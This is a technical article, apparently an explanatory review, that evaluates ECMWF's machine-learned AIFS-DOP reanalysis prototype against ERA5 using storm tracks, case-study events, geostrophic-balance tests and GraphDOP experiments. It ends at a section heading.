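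AIFS-DOP also reproduces both the circulation's seasonal movement and the subtropical jets, belts of strong westerly wind at around 30° latitude and 12 km altitude. Its ability to reproduce the northern jet is not very surprising, because airliners cruise near that height and report the wind. The southern jet crosses oceans with much less air traffic, so AIFS-DOP must rely more on satellites there.

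### The tropical circulation

AIFS-DOP captures the broad structure of the Hadley cells, the tropical circulations in which air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at high altitude, sinks at around 30° latitude and returns near the surface as the trade winds. However, ECMWF lists some aspects of the meridional (north–south) circulation among the weaker results, without specifying which.

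The Hadley circulation is hard to get right because its average north–south winds are light. They average perhaps 2 m/s, while a subtropical jet can average 40 m/s. An error of 0.5 m/s is about 1% of the jet's speed but a quarter of the Hadley flow's.

Even smaller errors in the average wind imply large movements of air. If the average northward wind at 30°N were 0.1 m/s too strong at every height, it would carry an extra 35 billion kg of air per second into the region north of it. Average surface pressure there would rise by about 2.4 hPa a day, which does not happen. An NWP model has a mass-conservation equation that links winds to pressure changes. AIFS-DOP has no such equation, and an error of 0.1 m/s adds almost nothing to a squared-error loss when individual wind errors are a few metres per second.

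The Intertropical Convergence Zone is the belt near the equator where the trade winds meet and air rises, producing heavy rain. It moves north and south over the year, and AIFS-DOP reproduces this migration. It also reproduces the South Pacific Convergence Zone, a band of cloud and rain that runs south-east from near New Guinea, and the subtropical areas where winds spread apart. Meteorologists can locate all of these features from the divergence of the wind,

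D = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y

where u is the eastward wind, v is the northward wind, and x and y are distances east and north. Negative values mean that air is converging.

Divergence is a more demanding test than wind because it depends on small differences in wind between neighbouring cells. If the eastward wind u falls from 5 m/s to 4 m/s between cells 112 km apart, its contribution to divergence is about −9 × 10⁻⁶ per second. An error of 1 m/s in one of the cells could remove the convergence or double it. Weather stations, balloons and satellites also do not measure divergence directly, so the network had no observed values of it to learn from. The convergence zones are therefore among the better evidence in the average climate, especially since ECMWF finds that the large-scale patterns hold up where direct measurements are limited.

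### Storm tracks

Storm tracks are the regions that most travelling lows and highs pass through. The main northern ones cross the Pacific and the Atlantic, and a southern one circles Antarctica. ECMWF's scientists mapped them using the standard deviation of geopotential height,

s = √( mean of (z − z̄)² )

where z is that height at one place and time, and z̄ is its average there. If the height alternates between 5,400 m and 5,600 m as storms pass, s is 100 m. In a region of settled weather, it might be 30 m.

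ECMWF calculated storm tracks for both hemispheres in December–February and June–August, using data from 2002 to 2021, or about 7,200 six-hourly maps for each season. According to ECMWF, AIFS-DOP puts the storm tracks in the expected places, with broadly realistic intensity and the right changes between seasons.

The southern storm track is the most informative part of this result because direct measurements are scarce over the Southern Ocean. A network that failed to use satellite data there would probably produce weak, blurred storms, making the variability clearly too low.

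The standard deviation doesn't show whether each storm occurred on the right day, and two kinds of error can partly cancel in it. If AIFS-DOP made every high and low 10% too weak, s would fall from 100 m to 90 m. Adding independent random errors of 30 m to the maps would raise it to √(90² + 30²), or about 95 m, which is hard to distinguish from 100 m on a coloured map.

### El Niño and La Niña

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that occurs every two to seven years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Researchers identify them from sea-surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from the normal temperature for the time of year. ECMWF reports that AIFS-DOP represents both the anomalies and the changes in tropical circulation that go with them.

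Ships and buoys measure sea-surface temperature directly, so the anomalies mostly show that the network uses those measurements sensibly. The circulation is a better test. During El Niño, the main area of rising air shifts east from around Indonesia towards the central Pacific, and the trade winds weaken. Few stations in the central Pacific launch balloons, so AIFS-DOP has to infer much of this change from satellites and scattered surface reports. It also has to reproduce El Niños in the right years, whereas a freely running climate model can produce realistic El Niños but their timing will not match the real ones.

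The record includes the very strong El Niños of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16. The earliest is the hardest to reconstruct because the moored buoys that now monitor the equatorial Pacific did not yet exist. Separate results for the three events would have been useful, but ECMWF's article does not give them.

### The Great Storm of 1987

On the night of 15–16 October 1987, a deep low moved from the Bay of Biscay across southern England. Its central pressure fell to about 953 hPa. The storm killed 18 people in England and blew down about 15 million trees. It also caused severe damage in north-western France.

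In ECMWF's maps of wind speed and pressure, AIFS-DOP reproduces the storm's large-scale structure. This is encouraging for the early part of the record because the storm came eleven years before the first AMSU-A satellite instrument, although it struck one of the most densely observed parts of the world.

AIFS-DOP is at a disadvantage with a storm that develops this quickly because it lacks later observations. ERA5's midnight analysis can use reports from the low's whole passage across England, while AIFS-DOP must estimate the low's position and depth from earlier reports, many from when it was still over the sea.

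A coarse dataset cannot resolve some of the winds that caused the damage. Meteorologists have attributed some of the strongest gusts to a sting jet, a narrow stream of air that descends from the cloud near a storm's centre. Sting jets are typically a few tens of kilometres wide and last a few hours, so one could fit inside a single AIFS-DOP cell and begin and end between two analyses.

### The Antarctic polar-vortex split of 2002

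In winter, a belt of strong westerly winds called the polar vortex circles Antarctica in the stratosphere. In late September 2002 the vortex stretched and split in two, and the ozone hole split with it. This was the first major breakdown of the southern vortex that scientists had observed.

AIFS-DOP's map of the 50 hPa level shows two low centres on either side of Antarctica, with steep gradients around them. The features were well over a thousand kilometres across, so a 112 km grid is more than adequate to resolve them. Of the four events, this one best tests whether the model follows observations or falls back on a typical pattern. An average September map has a single vortex over the pole, so a network that relied on the average would have missed the split. AIFS-DOP may have learned what a split looks like from the Arctic, where splits are more common, but it still needed the satellite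 data to place this one correctly.

ERA5 is an imperfect reference for this event. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes an ECMWF model for longer-range forecasts, mentions a known temperature bias in ERA5's lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006. An error of 1 K throughout the layer between 100 and 50 hPa would change the height of the 50 hPa level by about 20 m, which is much too small to create or hide a split vortex but would matter when comparing exact heights.

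### Hurricane Irma in 2017

Irma crossed the northern Caribbean in September 2017 as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category, and later struck Cuba and Florida. Its sustained winds peaked at about 155 knots (285 km/h), and its central pressure fell to about 914 hPa.

AIFS-DOP reproduces the large-scale structure but underestimates the intensity. ECMWF considers this normal for a 112 km grid. A rough calculation supports that explanation. A standard idealised formula for the pressure in a hurricane is

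p(r) = p_c + (p_n − p_c) exp[−(R/r)ᴮ]

where

- r is the distance from the centre
- p_c is the central pressure, here 914 hPa
- p_n is the pressure well outside the storm, here taken as 1,012 hPa
- R is the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, here taken as 30 km
- B controls how sharply the pressure changes, here taken as 1.5.

Averaging this pressure over an area the size of one AIFS-DOP cell, centred on the storm, gives about 963 hPa. The averaging removes half of the pressure drop even if the network makes no error. The average over an ERA5 cell would be about 917 hPa.

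ERA5 does not fully benefit from its smaller grid cells because a model needs several cells to represent the steep changes around a hurricane's eye. According to *AIFS-TC* (2026), ECMWF's AIFS has too coarse a grid for the inner core, even though its spacing of roughly 0.25° is about as fine as ERA5's. In forecasts for 70 storms in 2025, AIFS had an average error of 28.9 knots in wind strength, and its central pressures were 10.2 hPa too high on average. ERA5 therefore probably underestimates Irma's strength too, so a reanalysis that shows a weaker Irma than ERA5 does is even further from the hurricane's real strength.

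*AIFS-TC* also describes a correction that cuts the average wind error to 10.8 knots without requiring a new forecasting model. A similar correction might give users of a coarse reanalysis better estimates of hurricane strength, but it would not restore the structure missing from the maps.

### The atmospheric river of October 2021

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of very moist air, often a few hundred kilometres wide and thousands long. *Field campaign data in observation-driven AI weather prediction*, by Lean, Alexe and colleagues, includes a case study of an atmospheric river at 12:00 UTC on 24 October 2021. This is probably the same event as the one in ECMWF's article. It brought extreme rain to northern California that day, including about 138 mm in Sacramento, a one-day record for the city.

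ECMWF's map covers the west coast of North America, and AIFS-DOP again reproduces the large-scale structure. A band 500 km wide spans four or five grid cells, which is enough to show where it is and where it reaches land, but not to reconstruct the rainfall in detail. Much of the rain falls when mountains force the moist air upwards, and the Sierra Nevada is only about as wide as one cell. The data probably also make this the easiest of the four events, because satellite observations were far better in 2021 than in 1987.

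### Why small features are weak

Some features of the four events are weaker or smoother in AIFS-DOP than in ERA5. ECMWF also reports less small-scale kinetic energy across the dataset. Researchers usually measure this by splitting a wind map into waves of different lengths and calculating the energy in each. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of wind speed, so waves with 70% of the correct amplitude have 49% of the correct energy.

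The coarse grid explains part of the loss. A wave needs at least two grid points, one for its peak and one for its trough. AIFS-DOP's 112 km grid therefore cannot represent waves shorter than 224 km, however well the network learns. The limit for ERA5 is 62 km.

A squared-error loss can weaken longer waves too. If a storm is equally likely to be in either of two positions, a model trained with this loss can produce two lows, each half as deep as the real storm. The winds in each low are half as strong, so each has a quarter of the storm's kinetic energy, and together they have half.

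Usually the uncertainty is not between two places but over a range of positions. Suppose the network knows the shape of a wave but is unsure of its position, with a typical error σ. If the possible errors follow a bell curve, averaging over them multiplies the height of the wave by

exp(−2π²σ²/L²)

where L is the wavelength. The table shows the effect of a 50 km uncertainty.

| Wavelength | Wave height remaining | Kinetic energy remaining |
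| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 km | 99% | 98% |
| 1,000 km | 95% | 91% |
| 500 km | 82% | 67% |
| 250 km | 45% | 21% |

A 112 km grid can represent all four of these waves, but averaging barely changes the longest and removes most of the energy from the shortest. This matches the general pattern in ECMWF's results, where storm tracks are realistic and small-scale winds are weak. It also suggests that smoothing should be worse where observations are poor and positions are less certain.

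ECMWF's scientists probably used a squared-error loss for AIFS-DOP. Boucher and colleagues reported in the winter of 2025/26 that its predecessor, GraphDOP, used weighted mean square error, and in April 2026 they still listed training with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as a next step. CRPS compares the whole range of an ensemble's predictions with what happened, so a network trained with it can represent uncertainty by producing several different sharp maps instead of averaging them into one.

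ECMWF has already tried both kinds of training for AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes the single-forecast version, which is trained with mean square error. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes an ensemble version that does not smooth its forecasts and keeps a realistic level of variability even in long forecasts. Both models learned from complete maps, so the ensemble version's training method may not work as well with scattered observations. Still, its results suggest that ECMWF can reduce the smoothing without giving up machine learning.

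Two comparisons would show how much each cause contributes. The first would average ERA5 onto the 112 km grid before measuring its kinetic energy. Any shortfall that remained in AIFS-DOP would have to come from something other than cell size, such as the loss or the observations. The second would change the grid and keep the loss the same. ECMWF already runs AI-DOP daily on grids of about 100 km and 30 km, so it has most of what it needs for the second comparison.

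A smooth map that averages the possible states of the atmosphere is a good choice for someone who wants the most accurate single estimate of pressure at a given place, but it is poorly suited to studying extremes because averaging removes the highest winds and lowest pressures.

### How far ERA5 can serve as a reference

Close agreement with ERA5 does not mean that both datasets are close to the truth. If σ_A and σ_E are the typical errors of AIFS-DOP and ERA5, and neither has an overall bias, the typical difference d between them is given by

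d² = σ_A² + σ_E² − 2ρσ_Aσ_E

The correlation ρ measures how closely the errors of the two reanalyses match at the same places and times. If each has errors of 1 K, they differ by 1.4 K when the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) but by only 0.6 K when ρ is 0.8, even though their accuracy is the same in both cases.

AIFS-DOP and ERA5 share many observations and can contain the same instrument errors, so their errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. This problem is more serious when two datasets also share a model. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) compared ERA5 with the analyses that start ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. At the 500 hPa level, about 5.5 km up, the two typically differed by the equivalent of 2.5 m in height. They warn that this difference probably understates ERA5's true error because the two systems use the same observations and similar components.

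AIFS-DOP fills the gaps between observations without ECMWF's physical model, so its agreement with ERA5 is more informative than agreement between two ECMWF analyses, especially over the oceans. AIFS-DOP and ERA5 could still share a satellite error there.

Differences from ERA5 are also hard to interpret, because in a simple comparison, any improvement on ERA5 looks like an error. The larger temperature differences in the polar regions therefore do not show which dataset is more accurate.

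ERA5 is a weaker reference for extremes than for averages. *Beyond the record* (2026) looked for places where a month in 2022 broke the local ERA5 record for 1979–2021. ECMWF's newer high-resolution analyses, on a grid of about 9 km, also exceeded the record in 73% of these cases for heat, 56% for cold and 79% for wind. The paper attributes the differences mostly to the two models' typical climates, not to the weather in 2022. Failure by AIFS-DOP to reproduce a cold record from ERA5 would therefore be weak evidence of a mistake on its own.

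Resolution also affects the scores. Gupta and colleagues found that using a blurrier analysis as the reference can shift a forecast's apparent skill by about a day. Similarly, comparing AIFS-DOP with ERA5 at full detail penalises AIFS-DOP for lacking features that its grid cannot represent, but smoothing ERA5 too heavily hides AIFS-DOP's own smoothing.

Comparing AIFS-DOP with more than one reanalysis would help show which differences are errors. *MarsNet* compares the number of temperature observations with the spread among three reanalyses of Mars to find out where observations constrain them. Scientists could make a similar comparison for Earth using ERA5 and the reanalyses from NASA and the Japan Meteorological Agency. If those three agree closely and AIFS-DOP differs, AIFS-DOP is probably wrong, but a difference from ERA5 is much weaker evidence of an error where the three disagree with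 one another.

The results for the four events warrant extra caution because ECMWF's scientists chose the events. Famous storms are large, intense and usually well studied, so they may be easier to reconstruct than ordinary weather. The training data may also have included these four events. Even four randomly chosen events would be weak evidence, because a system that missed one event in five would still get all four right 41% of the time.

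The prototype contains enough weather for a much stronger test. Existing programs can find and follow every low in a dataset. Running one on both reanalyses would show what share of ERA5's storms AIFS-DOP misses and the typical errors in position and depth for the rest, with separate figures for the Southern Ocean and for the 1980s.

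## Tests of whether the fields obey atmospheric physics

ECMWF's scientists also examined whether the wind, temperature and geopotential fields from the AIFS-DOP prototype are physically consistent with one another. Comparing each variable separately with ERA5 cannot show this. In its basic form, the test needs no other dataset, so errors in ERA5 cannot distort it.

### How a plausible map can be impossible

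Suppose the pressure pattern over the North Atlantic implies a wind of 20 m/s at some point, but the wind map shows 14 m/s there. Wind errors of a few metres per second are common, and each map would look reasonable on its own. But an atmosphere that matched both maps would start to adjust at once, because the pressure difference would accelerate the air.

AIFS-DOP has no built-in equations linking the fields, so its training doesn't prevent them from contradicting each other. A typical loss measures the errors in temperature, wind and height separately, then adds them up. *Incorporating Multivariate Consistency in ML-Based Weather Forecasting with Latent-space Constraints* (2025) argues that most machine-learning forecast models ignore the physical coupling between variables because they weight the loss variable by variable.

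Learning the coupling between wind and pressure still helps the network reduce its training loss. Few cells contain a wind measurement, so a network that can infer wind from the pressure pattern will predict the next balloon's wind more accurately. But small inconsistencies between wind and pressure barely change the loss. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* acknowledges that machine-learned models are prone to breaking physical limits, for example by producing negative rainfall or mass imbalances. ECMWF added bounds to AIFS that keep some variables within a physically possible range. Such bounds prevent negative rainfall but cannot make the wind agree with the pressure.

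### Geostrophic balance

The main test uses the relationship between wind and pressure. On a surface of constant pressure, *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) writes the equation for horizontal motion as

DV/Dt + f k × V = −∇Φ + F

where

- V is the horizontal wind and DV/Dt is the acceleration of the moving air
- f is the Coriolis parameter, 2Ω sin φ, which depends on the Earth's rotation rate Ω and the latitude φ
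- k is a vector of length one pointing upwards
- Φ is the geopotential, which is roughly height multiplied by gravity, and ∇Φ is its horizontal slope
- F represents friction and motions too small for the grid.

In large weather systems away from the equator, the acceleration and friction terms are much smaller than the other two. Leaving them out gives geostrophic balance, in which the Coriolis force almost cancels the pressure-gradient force:

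∂Φ/∂x = fv

∂Φ/∂y = −fu

At 45° N, f is 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second, so a west wind of 20 m/s (eastward wind u = 20, northward wind v = 0) requires Φ to fall northwards by 0.00206 m²/s² per metre. Dividing by gravity, 9.81 m/s², shows that the pressure surface falls by about 210 m per 1,000 km.

### Deriving the Coriolis parameter from the maps

The two equations can also run in reverse, to calculate f from the wind and geopotential. Multiplying the first by v and the second by −u, then adding them, gives

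v ∂Φ/∂x − u ∂Φ/∂y = f (u² + v²)

and therefore

f = (v ∂Φ/∂x − u ∂Φ/∂y) / (u² + v²)

Lean and colleagues present this formula in slides as a check on the physical consistency of observation-driven models. The true value of f depends only on the Earth's rotation and the latitude, so scientists know it almost exactly. If a dataset's wind and geopotential are consistent, the value of f derived from them should be close to zero at the equator, grow in magnitude towards the poles and have opposite signs in the two hemispheres.

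In the example at 45° N, a map with the correct height slope but a wind of only 18 m/s would give f = 1.15 × 10⁻⁴, which is 11% too high and is the correct value for nearly 52° N. If the network weakened both the wind and the height slope by 10%, however, the derived value would be exactly right. The formula tests only whether the two fields agree with each other, so inaccurate fields can pass, including ones that put a storm in the wrong ocean.

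### Where the formula breaks down

The formula becomes unreliable near the equator because f is so small there that a slight error in the height slope has a large effect.

| Latitude | True f (per second) | Height slope for a 20 m/s west wind | Error in derived f if the slope is wrong by 10 m per 1,000 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 1.26 × 10⁻⁴ | 257 m per 1,000 km | 4% |
| 45° | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 210 m per 1,000 km | 5% |
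| 30° | 0.73 × 10⁻⁴ | 149 m per 1,000 km | 7% |
| 10° | 0.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 52 m per 1,000 km | 19% |
| 5° | 0.13 × 10⁻⁴ | 26 m per 1,000 km | 39% |

The balance also weakens in the tropics, where acceleration and friction are no longer small compared with the Coriolis force, so even a perfect map would give the wrong f there. Light winds make the estimate unreliable at any latitude, because the formula divides by the square of the wind speed. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), which applies a related test to AI-generated weather, avoids both problems by using only latitudes between 30° and 60° and by averaging wind speeds over the whole band before taking a ratio. For ocean currents, *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) instead gives less weight to points where the water's rotation is large compared with f.

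Curved flow breaks the balance because air needs a net inward force to turn. Around a low, the pressure gradient must supply this force as well as balance the Coriolis force, so the formula gives f + V/R instead of f, where V is the wind speed and R is the distance from the centre. For a 20 m/s wind circling 500 km from the centre of a low at 45° N, it gives 1.43 × 10⁻⁴ s⁻¹, which is 39% too high even if the map is perfect. The error has the opposite sign around a high, so averaging over many weather systems removes part of it.

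In their April 2026 slides, Boucher and colleagues showed GraphDOP's predicted west–east wind at 200 hPa, about 12 km up, beside the wind calculated from its own predicted geopotential. They also noted that GraphDOP produces more unbalanced flow near the surface. A good reconstruction should depart from geostrophic balance there, because friction slows the wind and turns it towards low pressure.

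### The result for AIFS-DOP

ECMWF examined the balance between wind and geopotential in the prototype reanalysis, including how the Coriolis effect varies with latitude. It reports that AIFS-DOP reproduces "many of the expected dynamical relationships and spatial patterns", and considers this encouraging evidence that the model has learned a physically meaningful representation of the atmosphere. ECMWF's article gives no error figures and does not identify the relationships that AIFS-DOP reproduces less well.

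The Southern Hemisphere would be the most informative part of a plot of f against latitude. Balloons measure both wind and height, so a network can learn the relationship between them from the well-observed northern continents. Between 50° S and 60° S there is almost no land apart from the tip of South America, so there are very few balloons. A realistic value of f there would mean that the network had extended the relationship to this region with the correct change of sign.

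Smoothing does little to make AIFS-DOP's maps fail a test of geostrophic balance. The geostrophic equations are linear, so if each of the possible states that the network averages is balanced, their average is too, although its winds are weaker. A model can therefore lose much of its small-scale kinetic energy and still pass the test.

*Run it Back* (2026) gives an example of this from two AI models that generate the weather leading up to a known final state. At the start of the sequence, furthest from the known state, the average 500 hPa wind in one model, Rewind-AR, was 1.1 to 1.8 m/s weaker than in ERA5. The wind implied by its height field was 0.9 to 1.7 m/s weaker, so the flow stayed as close to balance as ERA5's. In the other model, cBottle-video, the wind was 1.6 to 2.2 m/s weaker but the wind implied by the heights was only 0.5 to 0.8 m/s weaker, which is the kind of contradiction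 the test can detect.

Smoothing can make a model look better balanced than ERA5, because unbalanced flow occurs mostly at small scales. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and Aurora, were slightly closer to balance than full-resolution ERA5 at most levels, and a third, ArchesWeather, was much closer. Most of the differences disappeared after the researchers smoothed ERA5 to the models' level of detail. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) scores a model by how much its imbalance exceeds that of the reference data, since zero imbalance would be unrealistic.

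Random noise has the opposite effect, though AIFS-DOP's coarse grid reduces it. Suppose neighbouring heights have independent errors of 2 m and the slope at each point is calculated from the cells on either side. At 45° latitude, the error in the implied wind would be about 1.2 m/s on a 112 km grid and about 4.3 m/s on ERA5's 31 km grid. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model to capture* (2026), a machine-learning model produced unrealistically large unbalanced winds during Storm Poly, and smoothing its output brought it closer to a physical model's forecasts.

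*Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts*, an ECMWF conference abstract on AIFS by Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), reports systematic differences between machine-learning and physical models in the ratio of unbalanced to balanced wind, particularly in active mid-latitude regions. AIFS learned from complete, physically consistent maps, which AIFS-DOP did not have, so there is little reason to assume that AIFS-DOP does better. To test this, the most useful figures would be the ratios for AIFS-DOP and for ERA5 averaged onto the same grid, with separate values for land, ocean and each level.

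### Temperature, wind and height around weather systems

The second test covers how anomalies in temperature, wind and geopotential vary together around large-scale weather systems. One way to measure this is with a covariance:

C(r) = mean of z′(x) v′(x + r)

Here z′ is the height anomaly at point x, and v′ is the anomaly in the northward wind at a second point, a distance r from x. The average is over many maps. A positive value means high pressure at x tends to occur with a northward wind at the second point.

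Geostrophic balance determines the expected pattern. In a train of highs and lows at 45° N, with height anomalies of ±100 m and 4,000 km between successive lows, the height slope is steepest 1,000 km from the centre of each low, where it reaches 157 m per 1,000 km. The geostrophic wind there is about 15 m/s, from the south on the eastern side of the low and from the north on the western side, so C is negative to the east and positive to the west. The signs are reversed in the Southern Hemisphere.

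Temperature adds two more constraints, which *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats as separate tests. Under hydrostatic balance, the thickness of the layer between two pressure levels is proportional to its average temperature. Warming the layer between 850 and 500 hPa by 1 K makes it about 15.5 m thicker. Thermal-wind balance combines hydrostatic balance with geostrophic balance. If that layer cools northwards by 10 K per 1,000 km, its thickness falls by 155 m over that distance, so at 45° N the west wind must be about 15 m/s stronger at the top of the layer than at the bottom. A network could match the wind to the height at each level and still get the temperature between levels wrong.

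The matrix B in 4D-Var contains similar patterns. The same balances shape both, although B describes errors in a short forecast and this test concerns the weather itself. The ECMWF result suggests that AIFS-DOP has learned from examples much of what the designers of ERA5 had to specify.

Covariances are a better guide to smoothing than the derived Coriolis parameter, as long as the scientists do not divide them by the strength of the anomalies. In a developing storm, warm air usually moves towards the pole and cold air towards the equator, so the storm transports heat. If AIFS-DOP's wind and temperature anomalies both had 80% of their proper strength, the correlation between them could be exactly right while the heat transport was only 64% of the real value. ECMWF's description of the results does not distinguish between a realistic correlation and a realistic heat transport.

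Neither test shows how AIFS-DOP would respond to a change in its input. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested this in four AI models, including GraphCast, by inserting corrected winds and checking whether temperature and geopotential adjusted. GraphCast's response was balanced outside the tropics, but inserting corrected winds in the tropics increased its temperature and geopotential errors. A similar experiment on AIFS-DOP could add or remove a single balloon's wind measurement and compare the resulting change in the height map with the change 4D-Var makes.

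### Evidence from the earlier model, GraphDOP

ECMWF has published more detailed experiments on whether GraphDOP, the predecessor of AIFS-DOP, can learn physical relationships from observations alone. These experiments do not measure the quality of the prototype reanalysis, which came from a different network with a longer input window.

*Learning from nature* examined whether GraphDOP combines different instruments into one internal picture of the atmosphere. The team trained it on data from January 2013 to June 2022 and examined its forecasts for January 2023. In one case, they compared its predictions for an infrared sounder, a visible-light camera and cloud cover as reported from the ground. The same cloud structures appeared in all three, even over the South Pacific, where surface reports of cloud are rare. The visible-light predictions covered places that had been dark during the input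 period, so the information about cloud must have come from other instruments. The cloud-cover map also contained some false patches over the western United States and North Africa, possibly connected with individual weather stations.

The same study tested whether GraphDOP separates the state of the atmosphere from the effect of an instrument's viewing angle. A microwave sounder scans from side to side and looks through more air at the edges of its scan, which changes the reading in one channel by around 10 K. GraphDOP predicted that channel with a typical error of about 0.2 K. When the researchers set every viewing angle to straight down, the scan pattern vanished from the predictions and the contrasts between air masses remained. This is good evidence that GraphDOP learned an observation operator, because the satellite never takes a whole scan looking straight down.

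In the experiment most relevant to reanalysis, a separately trained version of GraphDOP received only infrared data from two Meteosat satellites, which view the same side of the Earth, as input. Its training targets still included conventional observations from around the world. On 6 January 2023, the model placed a deep low south of Iceland quite accurately and got its pressure roughly right, although infrared radiances do not measure surface pressure. It also reproduced the jet stream and the warm and cold air around the low.

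Outside the satellites' view, the maps became almost featureless. Deep lows over the North Pacific were missing, and the errors were about as large as those of a long-term average. Some skill remained between 70° and 100° E, downwind of the observed region. A long-term average is close to geostrophic balance, so a reanalysis that drifted towards it in a poorly observed region could pass the Coriolis test while missing every storm there.

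GraphDOP also reproduced changes over time. In a forecast from 4 January 2023, a small disturbance near Newfoundland deepened by around 50 hPa in two days, in close agreement with ECMWF's analysis. Lean and colleagues' slides include a subtler example, the semi-diurnal atmospheric tide. The Sun's heating of the atmosphere produces two pressure peaks a day, and the slides measure them with

S₂* = (p₀ + p₁₂ − p₆ − p₁₈) / 4

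where the subscripts are hours of the day. If the pressure is 1,013 hPa at hours 0 and 12 and 1,011 hPa at hours 6 and 18, the result is 1 hPa. A simple once-a-day cycle cancels out. The slides show a map of the tide from GraphDOP beside one from ERA5. Barometers record the tide directly, so its presence near weather stations is not surprising, but a coherent pattern across the oceans requires the model to connect scattered stations, ships and buoys. The prototype's four maps a day would be enough for the same calculation.

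#### Which observations GraphDOP uses

A model could produce realistic maps for the wrong reasons. In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a small change in each input observation would alter a chosen prediction. They used the automatic differentiation that trains the network, but kept its weights fixed and differentiated with respect to the observations.

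The researchers first examined how microwave readings affected GraphDOP's prediction of air temperature 12 hours ahead at Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean. Early in training, the readings had little effect. After 50,000 training steps, the most influential readings lay west of the island, where the prevailing wind comes from. The network's design restricts how far information can travel between latitudes but does not favour west over east, so GraphDOP must have learned the direction from data.

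In a second case, the remains of Hurricane Martin reached Ireland on 8 November 2022. For a forecast made one day earlier, the humidity readings that most affected the predicted pressure in Ireland lay slightly to the west, around the storm. For forecasts made two and three days earlier, they lay further west, around the low-pressure systems at that time. Laloyaux and colleagues compare this with the way 4D-Var infers wind by following moisture, but call this interpretation speculative.

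ECMWF researchers estimated how much each type of observation reduced GraphDOP's forecast errors in early 2023. Temperature measurements helped reduce wind errors, as expected if the model has learned how the two are related. Two microwave channels that mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere made the forecasts worse, so GraphDOP did not interpret every instrument correctly.

#### Links between air, ocean, land and ice

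*Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* (2025) describes three forecasts from 2022 by a version of GraphDOP trained on observations from 2000 to 2020. GraphDOP represents the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice in one internal state, whereas numerical weather prediction systems usually have a separate model for each.

The first forecast covered ten days of rapid freezing in the Arctic in October. GraphDOP reproduced the overall growth of the ice, as seen in microwave radiances, but predicted too little ice in Baffin Bay, where it had also predicted a flow of warm air that did not occur. In the second forecast, Hurricane Ian left a band of cooler water along its track, as hurricanes do when they stir up the sea. This band was sharper in GraphDOP than in ERA5 and agreed with a separate satellite-based record. GraphDOP predicted waves that were too high at landfall, where it kept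 the winds strong for too long, and it substantially underestimated the depth of the hurricane.

The third was the July heatwave in western Europe. GraphDOP captured its spread from Iberia, but its temperatures for the United Kingdom were too low. Its soil moisture there was also too high, and moist soil keeps the air cooler because more of the Sun's energy goes into evaporation.

In each case, an error in one part of the system came with a matching error in another. This supports the idea that GraphDOP learned how the parts are connected, but also shows that a physically consistent forecast can be wrong. Three cases selected by the developers cannot establish how often the connections hold. GraphDOP could also produce a cold wake from a correlation learned from past storms, without representing the mixing below the surface.

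### Conservation of mass, energy and water

A balance describes how fields fit together at one moment. Conservation concerns what happens between moments: air, energy and water can move or change form, but the totals have to add up. For water in a column of air,

∂W/∂t + ∇·Q = E − P

where W is the amount of water in the column, ∇·Q is the net amount that the wind carries out of it, E is evaporation and P is precipitation. If 5 mm of water evaporates into a column in a day, 8 mm falls as rain and the amount in the air stays the same, the wind must bring in 3 mm.

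AIFS-DOP makes each analysis separately, and no equation requires the change from one analysis to the next to match the flow of air or water. The analyses could therefore reproduce every average relationship between wind and height without conserving air or water. ECMWF's article reports tests of balance and covariance, but no budget for mass, energy or water.

Smoothing is a greater problem for these budgets than for geostrophic balance because the transport of water depends on humidity multiplied by wind. Suppose a coast is equally likely to have a 20 m/s onshore wind with 12 g of water vapour per kilogram of air, or no wind with 4 g. The average of humidity times wind is 120. A map of the averages shows a 10 m/s wind and 8 g, whose product is 80, so a third of the transport is lost. Atmospheric rivers are particularly prone to this error because they combine strong winds with very moist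 air.

Closing the mass budget in each grid cell would be difficult for any dataset. A surface pressure rise of 1 hPa in six hours requires an average convergence through the column of only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per second. An error of 1 m/s in the wind difference between neighbouring AIFS-DOP cells creates a false convergence almost 200 times as large at the height where it occurs. Errors at different heights partly cancel, but probably not enough to close the budget.

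ERA5 is also an imperfect standard. Its NWP model limits imbalances during each forecast, but the corrections from observations can add or remove air, heat and water. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that data assimilation causes small departures from hydrostatic balance in ERA5, equivalent to about 0.1 K at 500 hPa. AIFS-DOP's budget errors should therefore be compared with ERA5's rather than with zero.

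A good first test would be whether the total mass of dry air stays practically constant, as it should. Scientists can estimate this mass from surface pressure and humidity without using the wind. An error of 0.1 hPa in the global average pressure is equivalent to about 500 billion tonnes of air. A water budget would also need estimates of rainfall and evaporation. Without a water budget, the prototype is a reasonable basis for studying how wind and pressure vary together in large storms, but a poor one for calculating how much water the atmosphere carries from ocean to land.

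## Comparison with observations that neither system used

ECMWF's scientists also compared the prototype with observations that AIFS-DOP had not trained on and ERA5 had not assimilated, because physically consistent maps can still be inaccurate. At a consistent resolution, AIFS-DOP's errors in upper-level winds were close to ERA5's. For some surface variables, its errors fell between those of ERA5 and ERA-Interim. Relative humidity was too high in some very dry parts of the atmosphere. ECMWF's article gives no error figures for these results and does not name the instruments, places or years. It also does not explain how the scientists made sure the observations were independent.

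### Why independence matters

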